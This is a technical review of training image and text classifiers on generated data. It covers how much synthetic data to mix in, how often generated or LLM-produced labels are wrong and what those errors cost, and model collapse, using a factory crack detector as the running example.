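The guarantee requires the generator to cover the real images, but the generated images need not be realistic. For example, a generator that spreads evenly over ten times the range of the real images gives every real image a weight of 10, which is inefficient but bounded.

In brain imaging, this idea is called domain randomisation. *SynthSeg* (2021) trained a network to outline the parts of the brain without showing it any real scans. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes how a program makes the training images. The program takes a map of brain structures, deforms it at random, gives each structure a random shade of grey, and adds blur and other artefacts. The resulting images vary far more than real scans do, and their labels are exact because each image is generated from its map.

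Hoffmann compares such networks with the best alternatives. For removing the skull from adult scans, the network ranked on average at the 98th percentile of the methods tested. For warping one brain to fit another, one network ranked only at the 54th percentile, but its Dice score, which measures overlap out of 100, was just 1.3 points below the best.

Randomising shade works because a structure's label does not depend on its shade. A factory could likewise randomise the colour of the glaze and the angle of the lamp, but not the fine texture that distinguishes a crack from a scratch, because the label depends on that texture.

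### Does the worst case happen in practice?

Odunlami and colleagues tested current image generators on eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears. They had a multimodal language model describe each of 10,400 photographs and used the descriptions as prompts. FLUX.2 dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set, and HunyuanImage 3.0 generated 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200.

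A detector separated the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two sets hardly overlap. The researchers then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Testing it only on generated images would have made it look excellent.

Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier, since nothing in it favors inverting the real labels. The researchers also trained 90 networks of 14 kinds in the normal way, on generated data alone. For each generator, networks with lower error on its images tended to have lower error on real photographs, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92 for Qwen-Image.

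Synthetic error can therefore help rank students trained on one generator's images, but it does not predict how well they will do on real photographs or help choose between generators. In the ImageNet comparison, the student trained on Qwen-Image's images was almost perfect on that generator's images but the worst of all on photographs.

The guarantee is also far more pessimistic than typical results. The detector recognised generated CIFAR-10 images more than 98% of the time, so some set of images must be at least 25 times as common among real data as among generated data. A weight of 25 multiplies the limit on the error by five, yet about two of those generated images were as useful for training as one real image. Much of the mismatch was probably in details that the students did not use.

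### The best ratio in theory

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, treat generated data as a regulariser and work out how much of it to use. They start with kernel regression, a method for fitting smooth curves to noisy data. The usual error bounds were too loose to help, as they favoured either no synthetic data or an unlimited amount. The researchers therefore replaced the synthetic sample with a penalty that pulls the fitted curve towards the generator's curve, as if the supply were infinite. The best number of synthetic examples $M^*$ then follows

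$$M^* \propto \Big(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mathcal{D}}\Big)^{a} N^{1-a}, \qquad a = \frac{4r}{16r+1},$$

where $N$ is the number of real examples, $\sigma^2$ the noise in their labels, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distance between the true curve and the generator's. The number $r$ describes how smooth the curves are, and $a$ always lies between 0.22 and 0.25.

The best amount of synthetic data rises with the noise in the real data and falls as the generator becomes less accurate. With $a = 0.24$, having ten times as many real examples raises the best number of synthetic ones by a factor of only 5.8, so the best ratio of synthetic to real data falls by just over 40%. Increasing $\mathcal{D}$ from a ninth of the noise to the same size as the noise cuts the best amount by about a third. When $\mathcal{D}$ is zero, more synthetic data always helps.

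The formula gives only trends, because it leaves out a constant factor. Shidani and colleagues used it to predict a ratio for brain scans, where the best measured ratio was 2. The prediction was 1.958 from raw pixel values, but 0.12 after they rescaled the pixels, as many projects do. The close match is weak evidence, because the prediction depends on the chosen pixel scale.

The measured curves support the general shape, with the student's error falling at first and then rising as synthetic data was added. The task was to outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using 100 real scans for training and 0.25 to 8 times as much synthetic data. When the researchers stopped the diffusion model early, so that its images were still noisy, the curve became steeper. They recommend one to two synthetic examples per real one, and more only if the generator is exceptionally accurate. Their generator had trained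 on a large collection of other scans from the same source, and the tile factory has no comparable collection.

### Other ratios, and what they leave out

Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026), in *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, trained a student model to count branches in photographs of canola plants. They added synthetic images with exact counts from a hand-built growth model, testing every ratio from 0 to 29 synthetic images per real one. With 400 real training images and no synthetic ones, the average error was 1.069 branches. It fell to 0.988 at a ratio of seven, stayed low up to about 18, and rose above its starting value beyond about 22.

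The mix of labels mattered more than the ratio of synthetic to real images. At 45 synthetic images per real one, spreading the branch counts evenly gave an error of 1.700, while copying the real proportions gave 0.942. The matched result beats every ratio in the first experiment, so part of the harm that Darvishpour and colleagues saw beyond 22 synthetic images per real one probably came from the growth model's label proportions. Smoothing the real proportions slightly, which makes rare counts a little more common, gave the lowest error, 0.912. The comparison slightly favours the matched sets, because the team computed the real proportions from all 788 photographs, including the 288 in the test set. Doubling the number of synthetic images raised the error to 1.211, even with nearly matched labels.

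A ratio of counts is also incomplete, because a team can give synthetic and real images different weights. DataDream's ratio was about 31 by count but only 0.25 by weight, the measure used in Shidani and colleagues' theory. A factory can likewise generate many images to average out their chance differences, and keep their weight low to limit the generator's influence. Some error remains however many images it adds, as *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves for a simple model trained with mismatched synthetic data mixed in.

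### One experiment on X-rays and tiles

The experiment by Dushenev and colleagues is the closest to the factory's situation. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on about 50 real positives (images of the rare class), adding between 0 and 20 images generated by their FLUX.2 adapters for each one. They tested it on real images of magnetic tiles and on chest X-rays with a rare condition.

Two of their measures depend on a threshold, the probability above which the classifier reports a crack. Recall is the share of real cracks that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. F1 combines the two as $2pr/(p+r)$, where $p$ is precision and $r$ is recall. The third measure, PR-AUC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, so it depends only on how the classifier ranks the images.

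| Generated per real positive | X-ray F1 | X-ray PR-AUC | X-ray recall | Tile F1 | Tile PR-AUC | Tile recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.846 | 0.130 | 0.051 | 0.141 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.459 | 0.767 | 0.412 | 0.229 | 0.236 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.407 | 0.848 | 0.318 | 0.242 | 0.269 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.796 | 0.370 | 0.277 | 0.259 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.744 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.423 |
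| 10 | 0.615 | 0.738 | 0.570 | 0.251 | 0.304 | 0.495 |
| 20 | 0.537 | 0.741 | 0.540 | 0.235 | 0.311 | 0.658 |
| Generated positives only (20) | 0.439 | 0.738 | 0.465 | 0.310 | 0.375 | 0.614 |

On X-rays, F1 peaks at a ratio of 4, at more than three times its starting value. PR-AUC falls from 0.846 to 0.677 over the same range, so the student ranked the images worse. The student trained without generated images ranked them well but rarely gave any a probability above the threshold, so it found only 13% of the ill patients.

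Lowering the threshold alone would have fixed that. If F1 were at most $F$ at every threshold, precision at recall $r$ could not exceed $Fr/(2r - F)$, or 1 at low recall. The area under that limit reaches 0.846 only when $F$ is about 0.69. The student without generated images must therefore have had a threshold with an F1 of about 0.69 or more, which at least matches the best result Dushenev and colleagues report, 0.686. A team would have to choose that threshold using separate real images, and might not find the exact best one.

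Adding positives can act like moving the threshold. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, show that perfect synthetic positives have the same effect as giving the real ones more weight. Adding four synthetic positives for each real one multiplies the odds by five, so an image with a true probability of one in six scores 50%. Imperfect synthetic positives also add a distortion that adjusting the threshold cannot remove. Dushenev and colleagues weighted the positives to balance the classes, which in theory should have prevented such a shift, but a network that fits its 50 positives almost perfectly probably responds little to those weights.

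Hassanat and colleagues tested 91 ways of making synthetic examples of a rare class, mostly on medical and financial records. Compared with the best of three simple options (no change, class weights or a tuned threshold), the median gain in F1 was below 0.01, and PR-AUC did not improve. This is a good reason to include the simple options in any comparison. However, many of the methods interpolate between real examples without a pretrained model, so the result does not rule out gains from a pretrained image generator.

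Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, work out when synthetic data can improve the student's ranking of examples. If the student is flexible enough to represent the correct ranking, real data already lead towards it, and synthetic examples can help only by reducing random error, while adding the generator's errors. If the student is too simple, changing the balance of the classes can improve its ranking, which adjusting the threshold cannot do.

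On tiles the ranking did improve, with PR-AUC rising from 0.141 to 0.313 at a ratio of 4. The student trained only on generated cracks reached 0.375, and its F1 of 0.310 also beat every mixture. Dushenev and colleagues write that training without real positives performed worse than mixing, but on tiles that is true only of recall, which was 0.658 at a ratio of 20 and 0.614 without real positives. The averages imply that only about one in seven cracks reported at that ratio was real.

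The difference of 0.064 in PR-AUC between the mixture at a ratio of 20 and the generated-only set may be chance, so it doesn't show that real cracks harm the student. The two sets differ by about 50 real photographs among roughly 1,000 positives, a small change to produce a difference that large, and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs.

The test set is also a concern, because the tile collection has only 57 cracked images. If about 50 went into training, about seven were left for testing, and detecting one more or one fewer would change recall by about 14 percentage points. The paper also reports averages over five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn. If the researchers fine-tuned a single adapter on most of the 57 cracks, its training data included many of the test cracks, and the generated images may resemble them. The paper does not explain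 how the researchers kept the adapter's training images separate from the test images. Fine-tuning a new adapter for each fold, using only that fold's training cracks, would show how much of the improvement remains.

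## How wrong are the generated labels, and what harm do the errors do?

Dushenev and colleagues labelled every image from their crack adapter as a crack, without checking that it showed one. This is safe only if few labels are wrong or the wrong ones do little harm. Published error rates range from a few per cent to more than half, and some kinds of error do far more harm than others.

### Images that do not show what the prompt requested

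A label taken from the prompt is wrong whenever the generator leaves out the requested feature or adds one that wasn't requested. Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) measured both errors in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*. They prompted RoentGen, the predecessor of RoentGen-v2, with the name of a finding, such as "Pleural effusion", or with "No" before the name. Three radiologists, two of them still in training, judged whether each image matched its label, and did the same for real X-rays. The table gives the share of judgements that agreed with the label. Each figure is based on about 20 images.

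| Finding | Label | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (a hazy patch) | present | 27% | 42% |
| Lung opacity | absent | 62% | 93% |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | present | 92% | 48% |
| Atelectasis | absent | 22% | 63% |
| Enlarged heart shadow | present | 100% | 85% |
| Enlarged heart shadow | absent | 53% | 70% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) | present | 83% | 70% |
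| Pleural effusion | absent | 98% | 95% |

The radiologists also rejected many labels on real images, partly because they saw them at only 256 pixels square, so the generated column includes their mistakes as well as the generator's. Even so, prompts for an absent finding often failed. Radiologists accepted "no atelectasis" for only 22% of the generated images, so the generator drew a collapsed lung whether or not the prompt asked for one. It probably responded to the name of the finding and ignored the "No". An older type of generator that uses no text prompt reached 79% on the same label, though it did even worse at drawing opacities (7%). A factory that wants images of intact tiles would do better to ask for a smooth, even glaze and leave the word "crack" out of the prompt.

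Experts also disagree with each other, so any single error rate is uncertain. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025), two radiologists rated how well generated X-rays matched the reports for 150 cases, on a scale from −2 to 2. One gave the newer generator, ChexGen, an average score of 1.41 and RoentGen 0.73, while the other gave them 0.49 and −0.14. Both preferred ChexGen, but the gap between the radiologists was wider than the gap between the generators.

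Some errors are hard for a layperson to see. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a generated X-ray in which the hazy lower lungs look like a pleural effusion, but the curved fluid line that would confirm it is missing. Errors in everyday photographs can be more obvious. In *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025), prompting with only the class name sometimes produced a completely different object, and adding a real photograph to the prompt corrected this.

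Wrong labels in the generator's training set cause the same problem. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random. With 9% of the labels wrong, the share of generated images that matched their label fell from 94% to 84%, and with half wrong it fell to 41%. FID, which is computed without the labels, hardly changed. A generator reproduces the mixture it trained on, so if five of the factory's 50 photographs labelled as cracks showed intact tiles, about a tenth of the images generated as cracks would probably show intact tiles too.

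### Labellers that misread real photographs

A model that labels real photographs makes different mistakes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs by hand, with help from models, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. For the 48,114 photographs that show at least one ImageNet class, 8.6% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 22.4% of GPT-5.4's answers. The comparison favours the original labels because they came from the search that found each photograph, whereas GPT-5.4 had to choose among 1,000 classes.

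Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several language models as labellers of text in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*. The table shows their results beside those for photographs.

| Material | Labeller | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, 1,000 classes | GPT-5.4 | 22.4% |
| Everyday photographs, 1,000 classes | Gemma 4 | 25.1% |
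| Financial sentences, numerical claim or not | Llama-3-70B | 10.1% |
| Questions, 6 types | Llama-3-70B | 18.2% |
| News posts, 20 topics | Llama-3-70B | 26.0% |
| Relation between two things in a sentence, 9 types | Llama-3-70B | 52.5% |
| Relation between two things in a sentence, 9 types | GPT-4o | 43.5% |

Generated labels are less accurate for uncommon categories. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, had Qwen3-VL list the objects in photographs. For the average class, 77% of its tags were correct on COCO, which covers common objects, but only 37% were on Objects365, which covers many rarer ones. Ambiguous class names caused some of the errors. For example, "mask" meant a face mask and "marker" meant a marker pen. Xie and colleagues raised the figures to 85% and 53% by having the model propose a short list of tags,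 then checking each one using a clearer description of the class. A factory that uses "chip" for a missing corner should explain that in its prompt.

Small defects in factory images can be lost when a model shrinks the image. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) notes that many multimodal models reduce an image to 336 pixels or fewer on each side before processing it. In a 640-pixel photograph of a tile, a crack two pixels wide would shrink to about one pixel. A better prompt cannot restore the lost detail, but cutting the photograph into smaller pieces before processing might preserve it.

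### Images and masks that drift apart

When a generator produces both the image and the label, the two may not match even if each looks right on its own. Suppose a crack in a glaze is two pixels wide and its mask, equally wide, sits one pixel to the side. Half the marked pixels are then intact glaze, half the crack is unmarked, and the overlap between crack and mask is a third of their combined area. *Generate Aligned Anomaly* (2025) attributes such mismatches to methods that give little control over where the mask goes.

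*OSAGEN* uses the mask given to the generator only as a rough region for the defect. It makes the final label by comparing the generated image with the defect-free photograph used to create it. A small model trained on the few real defects classifies which differences are part of the defect, so its mistakes become label errors.

*SynSur* also redraws the mask after generation. A detector trained only on its synthetic images reached 79% of the real-data score when a rough overlap with the true defect was enough, but only 60% on a measure that also rewards precise outlines. Imprecise labels could explain part of the difference, but so could unrealistic defects.

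### Random errors cost examples

How much harm wrong labels do depends on their pattern as well as their number. Let $p$ be the true probability that a photograph shows a crack. If every label flips with the same probability $r$, the probability that the photograph carries the label "cracked" is

$$\tilde p = (1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p) = r + (1-2r)\,p.$$

As long as $r$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is. With unlimited data, a student model would therefore learn the same decision rule from these labels as from correct ones.

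With limited data, random errors make the rule harder to learn. The student has to detect whether $p$ is above or below 0.5 for each kind of photograph, and the errors shrink the difference $p - \tfrac12$ to $(1-2r)(p - \tfrac12)$. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the student needs roughly $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many. That factor is 1.56 when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.78 at 20% and 25 at 40%. A thousand photographs with 20% random errors are therefore about as useful as 360 with correct labels.

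In Peng and Jin's tests, random label errors harmed classifiers less than they harmed the diffusion model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.3% with correct labels, 95.1% with 9% of them wrong and 85.4% with half of them wrong. On the full ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, accuracy did not fall. It fell more on small sets, dropping from 62.3% to 50.8% on ten ImageNet classes with half the labels wrong. Peng and Jin trained for longer when there were more errors, so that every classifier was trained on as many correct labels, which hides some of the harm.

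Rare classes are also vulnerable to label errors. If 100 of 10,000 tiles are cracked and 2% of the labels are flipped at random, 198 intact tiles are labelled "cracked" and two cracked tiles are labelled "intact". Only 98 of the 296 tiles labelled "cracked" then have a crack.

### One-sided errors move the boundary

Labellers often make one kind of error more than the other. If a labeller misses a share $q$ of the cracks but never labels an intact tile as cracked, a tile with true crack probability $p$ is labelled cracked with probability $\tilde p = (1-q)\,p$. With $q = 0.3$, a student that reports a crack when its predicted probability exceeds 0.5 does so only when the true probability exceeds $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$. A tile with a 60% chance of being cracked gets a score of 0.42 and is classified as intact.

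Lowering the threshold to 0.35 corrects this if the factory knows $q$. It could estimate $q$ by running the labeller on its 50 known cracks. If the labeller missed 15, the estimate would be 0.3, give or take 13 percentage points, and the right threshold would be between about 0.28 and 0.42.

One-sided errors of this kind do not change the order of the photographs. That may be one reason why Xie and colleagues' student models lost so little, since they were scored only on how they ranked images. On Objects365, where most tags for the average class were wrong, a student trained on the generated tags scored only about five points below one trained on human labels. With the improved labels from a larger version of Qwen3-VL, the gap was 1.4 points.

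### Why errors made by a model are worse

The calculations above assume the same error rate for every photograph of a class, but a model's errors depend on what is in the photograph. The labeller that calls every thin corner line a crack mislabels 30 of the 10,000 invented tiles, or 0.3%, but it is wrong on 60% of the 50 tiles that have a corner line. Random errors at the same overall rate would probably affect none of those 50.

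The student learns the labeller's mistake and ranks corner lines above obvious fissures, even though the fissures are real cracks twice as often, so changing the threshold can't help. More photographs can't help either, because the labeller repeats the mistake on each new corner line.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express this as a sum. With $P$ the true labelling rule, $P_S$ the labeller's and $\hat P$ the student's,

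$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,\hat P)\big].$$

More data shrinks the student's distance from the labeller but not the labeller's distance from the truth.

They tested this by training student models on four text datasets. The students were RoBERTa, a language model of the same type as BERT. The labels were either correct or generated by Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, given three examples in the prompt. They trained each student five times. The table gives the students' F1, with every class weighted equally, and the share of test texts that received the same answer in all five runs.

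| Task | F1, correct labels | F1, 3B labels | F1, 7B labels | Same answer, correct labels | Same answer, 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 90% | 87% |
| Product categories | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 | 95% | 69% |
| Political manifestos, stance | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 82% | 30% |
| Abusive tweets | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 89% | 77% |

Training on model labels barely hurt performance on film reviews but hurt it badly on harder tasks, and a larger labeller did not always help. Most of the losses were in small classes. On tweets, the 7B model's labels lowered accuracy by 7 points, from 91.1% to 83.9%, but lowered F1 by 19 points. Students trained on model labels also stopped improving earlier as the number of examples grew, as the formula predicts. The instability matters in practice because two detectors trained on the same model labels could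 disagree about many tiles.

Ye and colleagues compared random errors with a model's errors more directly. They trained BERT to recognise nine relations between two things in a sentence. In some runs they artificially corrupted half the labels, and in others they used labels from language models, which were wrong about as often. The table shows accuracy for an ordinary student and for two methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, JoCoR and Ye and colleagues' own SiDyP.

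| Source of the wrong labels | Ordinary student | JoCoR | SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random class | 65.1 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Artificial, depending on the text | 59.8 | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| Always the same wrong class | 41.0 | 44.9 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 51.6 | 53.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 62.1 | 66.9 |

GPT-4o's labels were right 56.5% of the time and the randomly corrupted labels 50%, yet the student model trained on the corrupted labels performed better. With nine classes, random errors spread over eight wrong answers, so the right answer is still clearly the most common. A model's errors instead concentrate on a few plausible wrong answers.

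### What the remedies catch and what they miss

Entropy ranking looks for labels that the labeller itself was unsure of. It computes

$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$$

from the labeller's probabilities, which is high when they are spread over several classes. Lu and Smith replaced the most uncertain of the 7B model's labels, 5% or 25% of the total, with correct ones. Accuracy on manifestos stayed about the same (71.1% against 71.5%), and on tweets it fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. A labeller that is 99% sure that each corner line is a crack has almost no entropy there, so the ranking skips the very labels that do the damage.

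Lu and Smith got better results by running the labeller repeatedly with different examples in the prompt and using human labels wherever its answer changed. Students trained on these labels reached 81.6% accuracy on manifestos and 89.2% on tweets, close to the 83.6% and 91.1% reached with correct labels. By Lu and Smith's own figures, this remedy also made the students more stable on manifestos, where the share of unchanged answers returned to 82%, although they conclude that neither remedy improved stability.

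Agreement between unlike models is stronger evidence that a label is correct than agreement between runs of one model. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, an image-text model similar to CLIP, gave an ImageNet photograph the same label, it was wrong only 4.7% of the time, compared with 22.4% and 11.0% for the two models alone. However, the models agreed on only 68% of a similar set of photographs. In *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) send people the images on which the models' outputs disagree. But people never review the errors that the models share, and Ye and colleagues found that three language models tended to confuse the same classes.

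For questions about images, one model can check itself. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to write a question $Q$ and answer $A$ for an image. The model then answers $Q$ again from the image, giving $A'$, and reconstructs the question from the image and $A$, giving $Q'$. The score is

$$S = \sqrt{\mathrm{Sim}(Q,Q') \times \mathrm{Sim}(A,A')},$$

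where $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures similarity, usually between embeddings. Deng and colleagues kept the 20% of questions with the highest scores and retrained LLaVA on them together with its original data.

GPT-4o judged 85.3% of the kept answers and 59.9% of the discarded ones correct. Human volunteers, who checked a smaller sample, found a narrower gap, with 89% and 83% correct. By the volunteers' figures, 1,000 generated questions contain 158 wrong answers, and the filter removes 136 of them along with 664 right ones, so the error rate falls only from about 16% to 11%. Mistakes that the model makes both times also pass the filter. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that training on a model's own output can reinforce its mistakes.

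Relabelling data with a stronger model assumes that the model is right when it disagrees with the existing label. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed trained annotators a stronger model's answers for difficult images. The annotators adopted the model's answer or merged it with their own in about half the cases, and kept their own in the rest. Replacing every disputed label would therefore have introduced about as many errors as it removed.

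Noise-robust training keeps the generated labels but changes how the student learns from them. JoCoR trains two networks together and favours examples with a small loss, assuming that wrong labels are harder to fit. That holds for random errors, where JoCoR gained 8.4 points in Ye and colleagues' tests. It gained only 1.7 points with Llama-3-70B's labels, probably because systematic errors are as easy to fit as correct labels. SiDyP finds candidate labels among similar texts and refines them with a small diffusion model that works on label probabilities. It gained 12.7 points on the same labels, but only 1.5 on news topics, where it stayed below Llama's own accuracy (72.7% against 74.0%). SiDyP needs enough correctly labelled neighbours, and a mislabelled corner line's neighbours are mostly other corner lines, which may be mislabelled too.

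A small sample checked by an expert can reveal errors that no comparison between models will find. Prediction-powered inference uses such a sample to correct a total. With $N$ model labels $\hat y$ and $n$ expert labels $y$, it estimates the share of cracked tiles as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat y_i).$$

*Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) cites an image study in which labels that were 90% accurate gave unreliable confidence intervals, and a few hundred human labels fixed the intervals. This method corrects the estimate but not the individual labels, so a student model trained on those labels still learns the errors.

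Rare errors are also easy to miss. An inspector who checked 300 of the 10,000 tiles at random would have a 41% chance of seeing none of the 30 scratches mislabelled as cracks. Checking all 130 tiles labelled "cracked" would find all 30, but it would not find any cracks that the labeller had missed.

### What a filter throws away

Filters tend to remove unusual examples along with wrong ones, because both look doubtful. Suppose 5% of 1,000 generated cracks are hairlines, and a filter keeps 90% of the plain cracks but only 30% of the hairlines. That leaves 855 plain cracks and 15 hairlines, so the share of hairlines falls from 5% to 1.7%. The filtered set has fewer wrong labels but is less useful for the cases the detector most needs to learn. Lu and Smith's labellers did worst on small classes, so a filter that relied on their confidence would probably remove the largest share of examples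 from those classes.

*SynSur* kept 420 of 1,000 generated defects, chosen for their similarity to real defects and to the prompt. Scoring by similarity to the nearest real photograph favours near-copies, so a realistic but new kind of defect would score badly. *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (2025) uses image retrieval to discard wrongly generated defects, and would have the same problem if it judged them by similarity to known defects.

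Deng and colleagues varied how much their filter kept. The table shows LLaVA's scores on two question-answering tests (GQA and ScienceQA) and two tests of more open tasks (MM-Vet and LLaVA-Wild).

| Generated questions kept | GQA | ScienceQA | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.0 | 66.8 | 30.5 | 63.4 |
| Top 5% | 62.9 | 67.5 | 32.4 | 63.6 |
| Top 20% | 63.4 | 67.7 | 33.1 | 66.9 |
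| Top 50% | 63.0 | 68.8 | 30.4 | 62.8 |
| All | 62.9 | 67.5 | 30.7 | 63.7 |
| Bottom 20% | 62.9 | 66.7 | 30.4 | 64.4 |

Keeping 20% of the questions was best on three of the four tests, and keeping 5% was worse than keeping 20% on all four. The stricter filter left cleaner questions but a quarter as many, so the drop could come from fewer questions, less variety or both. The top and bottom fifths are the same size, and their scores differ by at most 2.7 points.

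Filtering within groups can limit the loss. Deng and colleagues took the top 20% of each type of question, so that no type disappeared, and the factory could do the same for each kind of crack. *RISE* discards the easiest questions as well as the hopeless ones, which leaves the difficult ones in between. The factory could also send doubtful images to an inspector instead of discarding them. At 30 seconds each, the time the slowest check took in the forest study, an inspector could review the 580 defects that *SynSur* discarded in less than five hours.

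## Does training on generated data lead to model collapse?

Suppose the factory fine-tunes a generator on its 50 photographs, generates 1,000 images of cracks and trains a detector on them. The detector can inherit the generator's faults, such as leaving out some kinds of crack, but this happens only once. Because the detector outputs labels rather than images, its mistakes cannot enter another generator's training data. Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety that builds up over several rounds as generators train on the output of earlier generators. The factory would start such a loop if it fine-tuned next year's generator on this year's synthetic cracks.

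Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named the problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They found that training indiscriminately on model output causes irreversible defects in language models and two simpler kinds of generator, as the rare parts of the original data disappear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed collapse to replacing the old data with generated data in every round. When they added generated data to the real data instead, the models did not collapse.

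### Eight definitions of collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Three define collapse as a rise in the model's error on real data, which must be catastrophic in one, unlimited in another, and of any size in the third. Four define it by a change in the model's output: variety shrinks to nothing, whole kinds of example vanish or blur together, rare examples vanish, or the model produces things unlike any real data. Under the last, a model has collapsed when extra data no longer improves it at the usual rate.

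Whether a result counts as model collapse can depend on the definition used. In one experiment, a face generator was trained repeatedly on a growing mix of data, and its error, measured by FID, doubled by the fifth round before levelling off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

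Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming forecasts assume developers delete all their data after each round, which large AI companies do not do. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so the group's assessment of it is not independent. The group does take seriously the loss of rare examples, which would hurt a crack detector most.

### A loop with 50 crack lengths

In a simplified example, a bell curve stands in for the generator, and the factory's crack lengths have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 mm. In the first round, the factory fits a curve to the lengths of 50 real cracks, using their average and variance. In each later round, it draws 50 lengths from the latest curve, discards all older data, and fits a new curve to the new lengths.

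The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own average. That average lies closer to the sample's points than the true one does, so the fitted variance comes out too small, on average by a factor of 49/50. The next round starts from the smaller value, and after $t$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma_t^2\big] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{50}\Big)^{t}\sigma^2.$$

The variance therefore shrinks by 2% a round. After 50 rounds, 36% of it is left, so the standard deviation is about 6 mm. The centre of the curve also moves, because each round's average differs from the previous one by chance and no real data corrects the drift. After 50 rounds, the centre is typically 8 mm from the true average, compared with 1.4 mm after the first round.

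Dividing by 49 instead of 50 corrects the bias, so the variance averaged over many repetitions of the loop stays at its true value. The variance in a typical repetition still falls to about 36% of that value after 50 rounds, while a few repetitions with very large variances keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by what happens with near certainty in a single run, because developers of large models cannot afford to repeat the whole process and average the results. With the correction, the drift of the centre grows without limit instead of levelling off at 10 mm, so the choice between 50 and 49 determines whether the loop meets one of the eight definitions.

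Now suppose the factory keeps all its data. In round $k$, the 50 new lengths are centred on the previous estimate and make up $1/k$ of the total, so they shift the estimate by only $1/k$ of their own chance error. The variance of the estimated average is then at most

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{1}{k^2} < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{50},$$

however long the loop runs, because the sum approaches $\pi^2/6$. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, show that this limit holds for almost any distribution, not only for bell curves. The table compares four choices after 50 rounds.

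| Lengths used for the final fit | Typical error of the average | Fitted variance, share of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 50 generated | 8.0 mm | 36% |
| 50 real and 2,450 generated | 1.8 mm | 97% |
| 50 real only | 1.4 mm | 98% |
| 2,500 real | 0.2 mm | 100% |

Accumulation prevents the runaway loss, but the generated lengths still add error, so the factory would do slightly better without them. If any rise in error counts as collapse, the accumulating loop has collapsed too.

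### Image and caption models in a loop

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, tested the loop on real models for ten rounds, starting with 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO. In one loop, they had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate an image for each caption, then trained it on the new images paired with the original captions. In the other, they had BLIP-2, a captioning model, describe the photographs, then trained it on those descriptions. They updated every weight instead of using LoRA.

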